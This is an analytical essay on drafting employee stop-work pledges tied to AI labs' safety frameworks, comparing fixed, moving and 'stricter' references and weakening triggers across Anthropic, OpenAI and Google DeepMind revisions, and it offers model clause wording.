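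| Reference | Text that applies on 25 February 2026 | What Anthropic has to do | Must the signers stop work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Version 2.0 | Pause training of the successor until the security is in place | Yes, unless the exception for competitors applies |
| Moving | Version 3.0 | Report the lapse, and delay only if certain facts about competitors hold | Probably not |
| Stricter of the two | Version 2.0, once the signers agree that it is stricter on this point | Pause training of the successor | Yes, with the same exception |

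With the fixed reference, the duty is fairly clear, because the pause in version 2.0 covers any model at least as capable as the one that needs ASL-3 security. But the pledge would also include that version's loopholes. Anthropic could invoke the footnote about careless competitors, and the signers would then have to judge those competitors' security. In another footnote, Anthropic wrote that if the policy is "unintentionally ambiguous", the company will act on the judgment of its Responsible Scaling Officer or chief executive. The company's executives could therefore still claim the right to interpret the policy the signers were enforcing, even though it had been withdrawn.

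The fixed reference might also have obliged signers to act much sooner. In May 2025, Anthropic excluded more insiders from the attackers its ASL-3 security had to stop. If its security didn't meet the older, broader standard when it released Claude Opus 4 that month and trained further models, Anthropic was already breaking version 2.0, and most signers wouldn't have known.

With the moving reference, the signers would be relying on version 3.0, which contains no general promise to pause. Anthropic could comply with that version by reporting the lapse as a departure from its latest Risk Report. Its commitment to try to avoid riskier practices applies only to ongoing changes, so it would not cover a temporary lapse of six weeks. A signer could cite the company's plan to maintain its ASL-3 protections, but a footnote describes such plans as only a summary.

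The dates create another problem for the moving reference. Version 2.2, in force from 20 to 23 February, still required Anthropic to restrict further scaling if it couldn't meet the ASL-3 standard. The trigger was therefore met on 20 February, and four days later Anthropic replaced the rule. The pledge has no term on whether a duty to stop work continues after an amendment. Signers would have good reason to disagree about this, with those who had already walked out thinking the duty continues and those still deciding thinking it doesn't.

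Many people would write a pledge like this one without naming a version, and in this example they would have learned what they had agreed to only once their jobs were at risk.

### The trouble with "stricter"

Tying the pledge to whichever version of the framework is stricter looks safest, because the lab can then tighten the pledge but can't loosen it. This works only if people can tell which version is stricter.

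One version of a policy is stricter than another if it forbids everything the other forbids and more. By this definition, neither version 2.0 nor version 3.0 is stricter. Version 2.0 forbids training past ASL-3 without the required security, which version 3.0 often allows. But version 3.0 requires a Risk Report every three to six months, which version 2.0 does not. Signers could compare single clauses instead, but which clause is stricter may then depend on the facts. If Anthropic had strong evidence that all its relevant competitors were protecting their most capable models better than ASL-3 requires, it would have to match them or delay under version 3.0, which could then be more demanding than version 2.0.

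Thresholds are even harder to compare. In version 2.0, a model reached the AI research threshold if it could do an entry-level researcher's work. Version 3.0 required it to fit two years of AI progress into one. The version 2.0 threshold looks easier to reach, but nobody can be certain that a model would always reach it first.

California's law shows when a "stricter" test can work. The state's Office of Emergency Services may let developers follow a federal incident-reporting rule instead of the state's if the federal rule is "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" the state rule. The test covers only one subject, and one office makes the comparison. That office must withdraw its approval if the federal rule stops qualifying. A pledge could copy this by limiting the test to a few listed clauses and naming a neutral party to compare them.

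Signers can also avoid ranking the two versions by pledging to stop work if the lab breaks either one. This is very demanding, because the lab could break an old rule by improving on it. Under version 2.0, Anthropic had to share summaries of its Capability Reports with regular-clearance staff. Version 3.0 replaced these with Risk Reports, which the same staff could read unredacted. Read literally, an either-version pledge would have required signers to stop work because the company had told its employees more. The pledge is therefore safe only for clauses that the signers have chosen one by one.

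### Keeping a fixed text usable

The one advantage of a moving reference is that signers benefit automatically when the lab improves its policy. But it also lets the lab cancel the pledge without speaking to anyone who signed it. For most pledges, a fixed reference is better, provided the drafter deals with the ways an old text becomes outdated.

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy shows how quickly a named version can become outdated. Its early checkpoint for models that could do a wide range of software tasks lasting two to eight hours was a useful warning in 2024, but would have given signers little information by 2026. People who joined the company in 2026 might never have read version 2.0, and managers could fairly ask why staff were enforcing a policy the company had openly replaced.

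The first remedy is to copy the relevant clause into the pledge, along with everything that affects its meaning. Copying one sentence is rarely enough. To understand the pause in version 2.0, a reader needs five other passages:

- the definition of "comparable or greater capabilities", which means at least as much effective compute;
- the description of the ASL-3 Security Standard;
- the footnote that excludes some insiders;
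- the footnote on who settles ambiguities;
- the footnote on competitors, which is in a different section and attached to the rules on policy changes.

Signers should decide which of these to keep. They might, for example, accept the definition but have their own referee settle ambiguities.

Signers should also keep a copy of the whole document. Anthropic's website still lists all nine versions, with marked-up comparisons for most of the recent ones, though not for version 3.0, which made the largest changes. But in the policy, the company promises only to keep the *current* version online, and California's law doesn't require labs to leave old frameworks up. Signers can prove that nobody has altered their copy by recording its checksum, a short code calculated from the file that changes if anyone edits it.

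Outside archives help, but someone has to check what changed between the saved copies. ConductAtlas (2026), a tracker of company policies, keeps dated and checksummed copies of the web page for OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework. In August 2026, it reported that OpenAI had updated the framework, but only the list of recommended articles at the bottom of the page had changed. Signers should archive the document itself and shouldn't treat an automatic alert as proof that it has changed.

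Finally, the pledge should have a renewal date, so that signers regularly decide whether the old text still makes sense. They should probably renew it every year, with an earlier review if the lab publishes a new version. For a legally required framework, that review should start after the lab's 30-day deadline for publishing its justification. OpenAI has no such deadline for its Preparedness Framework, so signers there may have to work out the reasons for a change themselves.

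For OpenAI, which is already rewriting that framework, the definition might read:

*"The framework" means version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, dated 15 April 2025, as copied in the schedule. A later version changes this pledge only for signers who agree to it in writing. Where the framework gives a task to a named group or officer, the pledge refers to whoever performs that task now. If the signers have become obliged to stop work, a change to the framework does not end that obligation. The pledge expires on 31 December 2027 unless the signers renew it.*

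The pledge refers to a fixed version of the framework, but the sentence about named groups lets references to those groups keep up with later changes. Without that sentence, OpenAI could make part of the pledge meaningless by renaming its Safety Advisory Group.

Some signers will drop out at each renewal, so a pledge that needs a minimum number of people may fall below it. The worst time for this would be just after the lab has weakened its policy, when management is explaining why the old rule was a mistake. The drafter can reduce the risk by keeping everyone bound to the old text until the expiry date, while signers consider a new one. If signers then disagree about the new version, some will be bound by one text and some by the other, so the pledge has to state whether both groups count towards the minimum.

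## Using a weakening of the framework as a trigger

A pledge that refers to a fixed version of the framework still binds its signers to that version after the lab replaces it. With a weakening trigger, signers must instead stop work when the lab adopts a weaker version.

A breach trigger doesn't cover a weakening of the framework, because a lab that rewrites its policy hasn't broken it. Gallagher notes that the law doesn't prevent such a rewrite.

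A weakening is also easier to prove than a breach, because the lab publishes and dates the evidence. It often comes well before the danger. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February 2026 and declared in November that it had reached its threshold for automated AI research, so signers would have had more than eight months to object, though they won't always get that long.

At least one signer should compare the full old and new texts whenever a lab publishes a new version, because a lab may update its framework without a press release. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* notes that the April 2026 version was Google DeepMind's only update released without one.

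The trigger's main weakness is that when a lab changes its framework, nothing dangerous has happened yet. When Anthropic dropped the pause, it kept all its existing safeguards, as GovAI emphasizes. Signers would have given up months of pay over something the company might do later.

### Three definitions of weakening

A drafter could define a weakening in at least three ways:

- **A, any loosening.** The lab removes or loosens any single commitment in the framework.
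- **B, listed clauses.** The lab removes or loosens a clause on a short list in the pledge.
- **C, overall judgement.** Reviewers named in the pledge find that the framework as a whole protects less than before.

The definitions lead to different results when a lab says it is only clarifying its text. Anthropic did this in April 2026, when it settled on the reading of its AI research threshold that is harder to meet. If any loosening counts, signers have to argue about what the old sentence meant. If only changes to listed items count, they have to argue about it only if the threshold is on the list. Reviewers who judge the whole framework would probably ignore the change.

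Labs also trade one duty for another. Anthropic gave up its pause commitment and took on Risk Reports and a public roadmap of safety goals. Under the first definition, that loss counts as a weakening regardless of what the lab added. The same is true under the list for any clause on it, but the lab can trade all other clauses freely. Only under the overall judgement do the additions count in the lab's favour.

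A new escape clause always counts as a loosening under the first definition. If the pledge instead lists specific clauses, the drafter has to write that an exception to one of them counts wherever the lab puts it. Otherwise, the lab can leave a listed clause untouched and undo it elsewhere, as Anthropic did with its footnote about competitors. Reviewers making an overall judgement would have to guess how likely the lab is to use the exception.

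A reviewer who asks only whether the policy already had an exception could also miss a change in how that exception works. GovAI observes that Anthropic's stronger safeguards depended on competitors both before and after February 2026, but that the default changed. Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could lower them if others were careless. Now it starts from weaker ones and promises to raise them only if competitors do or if it has a clear lead. As a result, the lab has to do much less when it is unsure what its competitors are doing.

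### Testing the definitions on past revisions

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have revised their frameworks twelve times since 2023. The table compares each revision with the version before it, as if employees had signed a pledge the day before the revision. The table omits OpenAI's planned rewrite because the company hasn't published the text.

For the listed-clause definition, the test lists two requirements: that the lab stop or hold back a model when safeguards aren't ready, and that it keep its model weights secure. A new exception to either requirement counts as a weakening, but a change to the thresholds at which they apply does not.

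No pledge has named reviewers, so the results for overall judgement are estimates. They rely on published reviews where these exist, and otherwise on whether the main changes all weakened or all strengthened the framework. "Disputed" means careful readers could disagree.

| Revision | A: any loosening | B: listed clauses | C: overall judgement | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 2.0, October 2024 | Met | Met | Disputed | New exception for careless competitors, but also a new AI research threshold |
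| Anthropic 2.1, March 2025 | Met | Not met | Not met | Dropped the promise to define the next level early, but added thresholds |
| Anthropic 2.2, May 2025 | Met | Met | Disputed | Weight security covers fewer insiders, though Anthropic argued that this hardly affects the risk |
| Anthropic 3.0, February 2026 | Met | Met | Disputed | Removed the pause, added Risk Reports |
| Anthropic 3.1, 2 April 2026 | Met | Not met | Not met | Looser wording on internal feedback |
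| Anthropic 3.2, 29 April 2026 | Not met | Not met | Not met | More power for the Long-Term Benefit Trust |
| Anthropic 3.3, May 2026 | Disputed | Not met | Not met | Weapons threshold easier to reach in one way, harder in another |
| Anthropic 3.4, July 2026 | Met | Not met | Disputed | Narrower AI research threshold, but a duty to disclose redactions |
| OpenAI 2, April 2025 | Met | Met | Disputed | New exception for competitors, but better protection against misaligned models |
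| Google DeepMind 2.0, February 2025 | Met | Met | Disputed | Pause became optional, but security recommendations became specific |
| Google DeepMind 3.0, September 2025 | Met | Not met | Not met | AI research threshold now needs past acceleration, but the framework covers manipulation |
| Google DeepMind 3.1, April 2026 | Disputed | Not met | Not met | Stealth moved to a lower category, but security went up |
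| **Total** | **9 met, 2 disputed, 1 not met** | **5 met, 7 not met** | **6 disputed, 6 not met** | |

A pledge triggered by **any loosening** of the framework would have been unworkable. Anthropic's employees would have had to stop work in April 2026 because the company reworded its description of how it collects comments on its Risk Reports. If each stoppage had lasted three months, they would have been off work for about 15 of the 24 months after version 2.0, counting overlapping stoppages once. Few people would sign such a pledge, and those who did would soon look for reasons why a change didn't count.

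The problem gets worse if the pledge also covers documents that are supposed to change. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company removed a goal from its roadmap on 19 October 2026 because it had met the goal almost three months early. The goal was to build an internal method for bypassing Anthropic's own misuse filters that was at least as effective as the combined efforts of outsiders who earn rewards for bypassing them. A signer who compared only the two lists of goals would not have known that Anthropic had met the missing goal.

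**Overall judgement** has the opposite fault, since no revision would clearly have met this test, not even the one in which Anthropic dropped the pause. Analysts at GovAI wrote that their first reaction to that version was rather negative and became more positive as they studied it. Three weeks after the release, they were still adding detail to their article about Anthropic's promise to match competitors' safeguards. If professional analysts take that long to settle on a view, signers whose pledge depends on that view can't find out quickly whether it has been triggered.

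The choice of reviewer could also decide the result. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called version 2 of OpenAI's framework "clearly better" in its subtitle, though also totally inadequate, while Mowshowitz called it a large retreat. Both assessments came from critics of OpenAI who had read the same two documents. A lab and its employees would probably spend weeks fighting over whom to appoint.

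The **listed clauses** definition did best. Five revisions met it, including those that removed Anthropic's pause and introduced all three labs' exceptions for competitors, and no routine edit did. Google could have contested one of the five because it replaced version 1.0 while still putting it into practice.

But this result makes the list look better than it is, because it is much easier to choose the right two clauses after seeing which ones the labs changed. An Anthropic employee in 2023 might have listed the promise to define the next safety level in advance, and might not have thought of exceptions for competitors. The list also missed a serious change, Anthropic's narrowing of its AI research threshold in July 2026.

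Adding thresholds to the list would have caught that revision, but four of the twelve revisions would then have been disputed. Six would have met the definition and two would not. Labs often rewrite thresholds and usually say that they are describing the same danger more accurately, which may be true. Signers will miss some weakenings if they leave thresholds out, but including them requires someone to settle the disputes.

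### Non-regression clauses in international agreements

Governments have faced a similar drafting problem in trade agreements, where a non-regression clause forbids a country to lower the protection it already gives workers or the environment. The clause is meant to stop countries from relaxing their rules to attract business and leading others to do the same. Critics fear something similar from AI labs.

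In their 2020 trade agreement, the European Union and the United Kingdom each promised not to "weaken or reduce" their labour and environmental protection below the level in place at the end of that year in ways that would affect trade or investment between them. Because the baseline is tied to a fixed date, neither side can lower it in small steps. The promise covers the overall level of protection in each area, so a government can replace one rule with another that works as well. Failing to enforce the rules also counts as lowering protection. If the two sides disagree, a panel of experts examines the matter.

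Environmental agreements can be vaguer. The Escazú Agreement, a 2018 treaty among Latin American and Caribbean countries on environmental information and justice, lists non-regression among its guiding principles without defining it. A pledge couldn't rely on an undefined principle, because every signer would have to work out what it requires.

A case between the United States and Guatemala shows how hard it can be to win under such rules. Both belong to a free trade agreement with other Central American countries and the Dominican Republic. In its labour chapter, each country promised only to "strive" not to weaken its laws, and no country could take a dispute over that promise to arbitration. They could enforce only the promise not to neglect existing labour law through a repeated course of action or inaction "in a manner affecting trade".

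American and Guatemalan unions complained in 2008 that Guatemala was letting employers dismiss workers for union activity without consequences. The US government took up the case, and in June 2017 an arbitration panel found that Guatemala had failed to make employers obey court orders at eight worksites, affecting 74 workers. The United States still lost, because it hadn't proved that these failures formed a pattern that affected trade.

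The case is only a partial guide because it was about enforcing a law rather than rewriting one. The United States needed witnesses from eight factories, whereas signers can compare two published versions of a framework. But the United States lost because it had to show an effect on trade, and the non-regression clauses that the EU and the UK agreed later include the same condition. A pledge would have an equivalent condition if its trigger applied only when the lab weakened its framework "in a way that increases catastrophic risk". Signers would then have to prove something that the lab's own experts often can't establish, although the condition sounds reasonable and many employees would want it. It is safer to ask whether the lab may now do something that the old clause forbade.

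The ruling also came nine years after the complaint. A pledge needs deadlines of weeks rather than years, because a lab may release several models while reviewers are still working.

### Google's weapons promise

The closest thing to a real test of a weakening trigger involved Google's AI principles rather than a safety framework. In 2018, after thousands of employees protested against a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage, Google published the principles with a list of applications it would not pursue, including weapons, and surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. The company removed the list on 4 February 2025. Two senior executives explained in a blog post that there was a global competition for AI leadership and that democracies should lead.

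Under the first two definitions, this would have been an easy case, assuming the signers had listed the weapons promise. Google deleted the whole promise, and anyone could see that. An overall judgement would have been harder, because the new principles also promised human oversight and respect for international law and human rights.

Google's employees had no pledge setting out what to do next. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that about 300 of Google DeepMind's London staff were seeking to join the Communication Workers Union and that at least five people had resigned. Staff objected to Google dropping its promise and to its work with the Israeli military.

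Meetings with management about voluntary recognition followed but didn't produce an agreement. According to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), a summary of a WIRED report, the Communication Workers Union and Unite applied on 12 November 2026 to the Central Arbitration Committee, the British body that handles such disputes. The unions asked it to confirm that they have enough support for a ballot that would bind the company. About 1,000 people in product-focused jobs would be eligible to join if the effort succeeds. A union official said that management had treated the talks as "an administrative box-ticking exercise". Google DeepMind replied that it had acted in good faith and listened to staff on both sides of the question.

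Steinhorn (2026), in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, wrote that the union would represent 1,200 employees and that he expected a vote soon. The organisers want a collective agreement that lets staff refuse some projects on ethical grounds, such as technology that would help governments kill civilians indiscriminately or conduct surveillance. They hope more than half of the office will vote. As of early December 2026, there was no result to report, and Google had not restored its promise.

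This is modest evidence that employees will organise after a company withdraws a promise. It also shows how slowly they organise without a plan. The application came 21 months after Google changed its principles, and the organisers still have not won the right to refuse work. If several hundred people had agreed in 2024 on how to respond to the loss of the promise, they could have started in February 2025.

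But most of them may have acted because of how the technology was being used, with the deleted promise as one more reason to distrust the company. Steinhorn traces much of the drive to what the Israeli military was doing with Google's technology in Gaza, and one organiser joined out of a general concern about authoritarian governments. Employees who read that their lab has replaced a commitment to pause with a duty to report have no such use to point to. A drafter should therefore list only clauses whose loss colleagues would immediately connect with a danger they already care about.

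### Whether labs would promise less

The main objection to a weakening trigger is that it punishes labs for having made promises. A lab that never promised to pause can't set off the trigger by withdrawing that promise. If a lab could lose months of its researchers' work by dropping a clause, its lawyers will advise it to publish fewer clauses or to stop revising the ones it has.

A simple model shows when this would happen. Suppose a lab expects a benefit *b* from adopting a clause, such as more trust from customers and governments. With probability *p*, it will later need to drop the clause and suffer a loss *c*. The lab adopts the clause if *b* is greater than *p* × *c*.

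Let *b* be 10 and *p* be 0.3. If the lab would lose *c* = 20 by dropping the clause, mostly through bad publicity, the expected loss is 6 and the clause is worth adopting. If a pledge raises *c* by 30, to 50, the expected loss is 15 and the lab does better without the clause. The lab's choice changes when *c* exceeds *b* ÷ *p*, which is about 33.

| Case | Expected cost | Does the lab adopt the clause (*b* = 10)? |
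|---|---|---|
| No pledge | 0.3 × 20 = 6 | Yes |
| Pledge that covers every way of dropping the clause | 0.3 × 50 = 15 | No |
| Pledge that exempts two out of three cases as justified | 0.3 × (20 + 10) = 9 | Yes |
| Pledge that covers every case, but the lab is surer of keeping the clause | 0.1 × 50 = 5 | Yes |

The numbers are invented, but the model shows which promises the lab would stop making. If the penalty for dropping a clause is 20, the lab adopts any clause it has less than a 50% chance of needing to drop. If the penalty is 50, it adopts only those with less than a 20% chance. The pledge therefore discourages the lab from making promises it thinks it may well break, but not those it is confident it can keep.

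Some of that loss would do little harm. Analysts at GovAI had already thought it unlikely that Anthropic would ever pause. But a clause with a 30% chance of being dropped will probably survive, and it might protect people while it is in force. Losing many such clauses would leave everyone worse off.

The benefit may not stay at 10 either. Governments and customers value a promise more if they believe the lab will keep it, and they have more reason to believe that when several hundred researchers would stop work if the lab broke it. If the pledge raised *b* to 16, the lab would adopt the clause even at the full cost of 50.

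The evidence on how labs respond is mixed. Anthropic wrote a thinner document for California's law than its voluntary policy, which supports the objection. Google DeepMind doesn't appear to have written a separate document for legal purposes, according to Frontier Risk, and it tightened its framework in April 2026, after the law took effect. So a lab can evidently strengthen its framework even when breaking it has legal consequences. But Google's framework contains so many recommendations and so few firm duties that Google gives up fairly little by tightening it.

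Labs need room to revise their frameworks. A pledge that froze every number in Anthropic's first policy would have preserved a testing schedule that Anthropic found too rushed.

A drafter can answer the objection in three ways, and each has a cost:

- **Exempt changes that tighten the framework.** This is the easiest, and signers have no reason to refuse it. With the two-item list in the test above, seven of the twelve revisions wouldn't have affected the pledge at all. It doesn't help with changes that loosen one part of a clause and tighten another.
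- **Allow justified changes.** In the model, the lab adopts the clause again once the pledge exempts more than about 56% of the cases in which it would want to drop it. Somebody has to decide what is justified, though, and a lab will always have reasons. Anthropic published several pages of them in February 2026.
- **Cover only clauses that the lab had already published when people signed.** The lab can then add new promises without risking a stoppage. But it may expect employees to add those clauses when they renew the pledge, so the signers should promise to leave new ones alone for a fixed period.

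The model also implies that a pledge can help the signers when a clause is already public. The lab then only has to decide whether to keep the clause, and the pledge gives it a reason to do so by making the consequences of dropping it worse. This matters most at OpenAI, which is still rewriting its framework. If its employees made a pledge now, OpenAI might put fewer new promises into the rewrite, but it would also have a stronger reason to keep the old ones.

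### A model weakening clause

The draft below uses a list. Reviewers decide only whether the new text protects as well as the old against the danger a particular clause was written to address, not whether the whole framework protects less.

*The signers will stop work if the lab adopts a version of its framework that removes or loosens a clause in the schedule, unless paragraph 3 or 4 applies.*

1. *The schedule contains only clauses that the lab had published when this pledge opened for signature. The signers may add a newer clause when they renew the pledge, but not until a year after the lab published it.*
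2. *The lab loosens a clause if the new version permits something that the clause forbade. It does not matter whether the lab changed the clause, a threshold or definition that the clause relies on, or an exception elsewhere in the framework.*
3. *The signers do not have to stop work if the lab restores the clause within 30 days of publishing the new version.*
4. *The signers do not have to stop work if, within the same 30 days, a majority of the reviewers find in writing that the new version protects at least as well against the danger named beside the clause in the schedule. The lab may send the reviewers its reasons. If they reach no majority, the signers must stop work.*
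5. *The 30 days end early if the lab does something that the old clause forbade.*

Paragraph 2 brings back the disputes over thresholds, but paragraph 4 gives them a deadline and a default. The default favours the signers because the lab chose to make the change and knows most about the reasons for it. A lab that finds this too harsh can show the reviewers a draft before it publishes, which would also give employees some warning.

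Anthropic's removal of the pause shows how the narrower question could change the reviewers' answer. GovAI's analysts came to view the new policy more positively overall, so they might well have let it pass if asked to review the whole framework. But they also wrote that dropping the pause made Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. If asked only about that danger, they would probably have had to answer that the new text protected less. Anthropic would then have had until 26 March 2026 to restore the pause.

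Paragraph 5 is for changes like the one in May 2025, when Anthropic narrowed its security standard and a 30-day wait would have ended three weeks after Opus 4's release. The paragraph helps only if someone can tell whether the company is relying on the looser text.

At OpenAI, the schedule could list two duties from the company's *Preparedness Framework Version 2* (2025): to halt development of a model at the Critical level, and to protect against misalignment before large-scale internal use. It could also list the company's promise to announce publicly when it lowers its safeguards because of a competitor. The reviewers might get their first case soon. If OpenAI's new framework replaces the halt with the documentation rule the company suggested in September, they would have to decide within 30 days whether a duty to document a dangerous model's risks protects people as well as a duty to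 stop building it.
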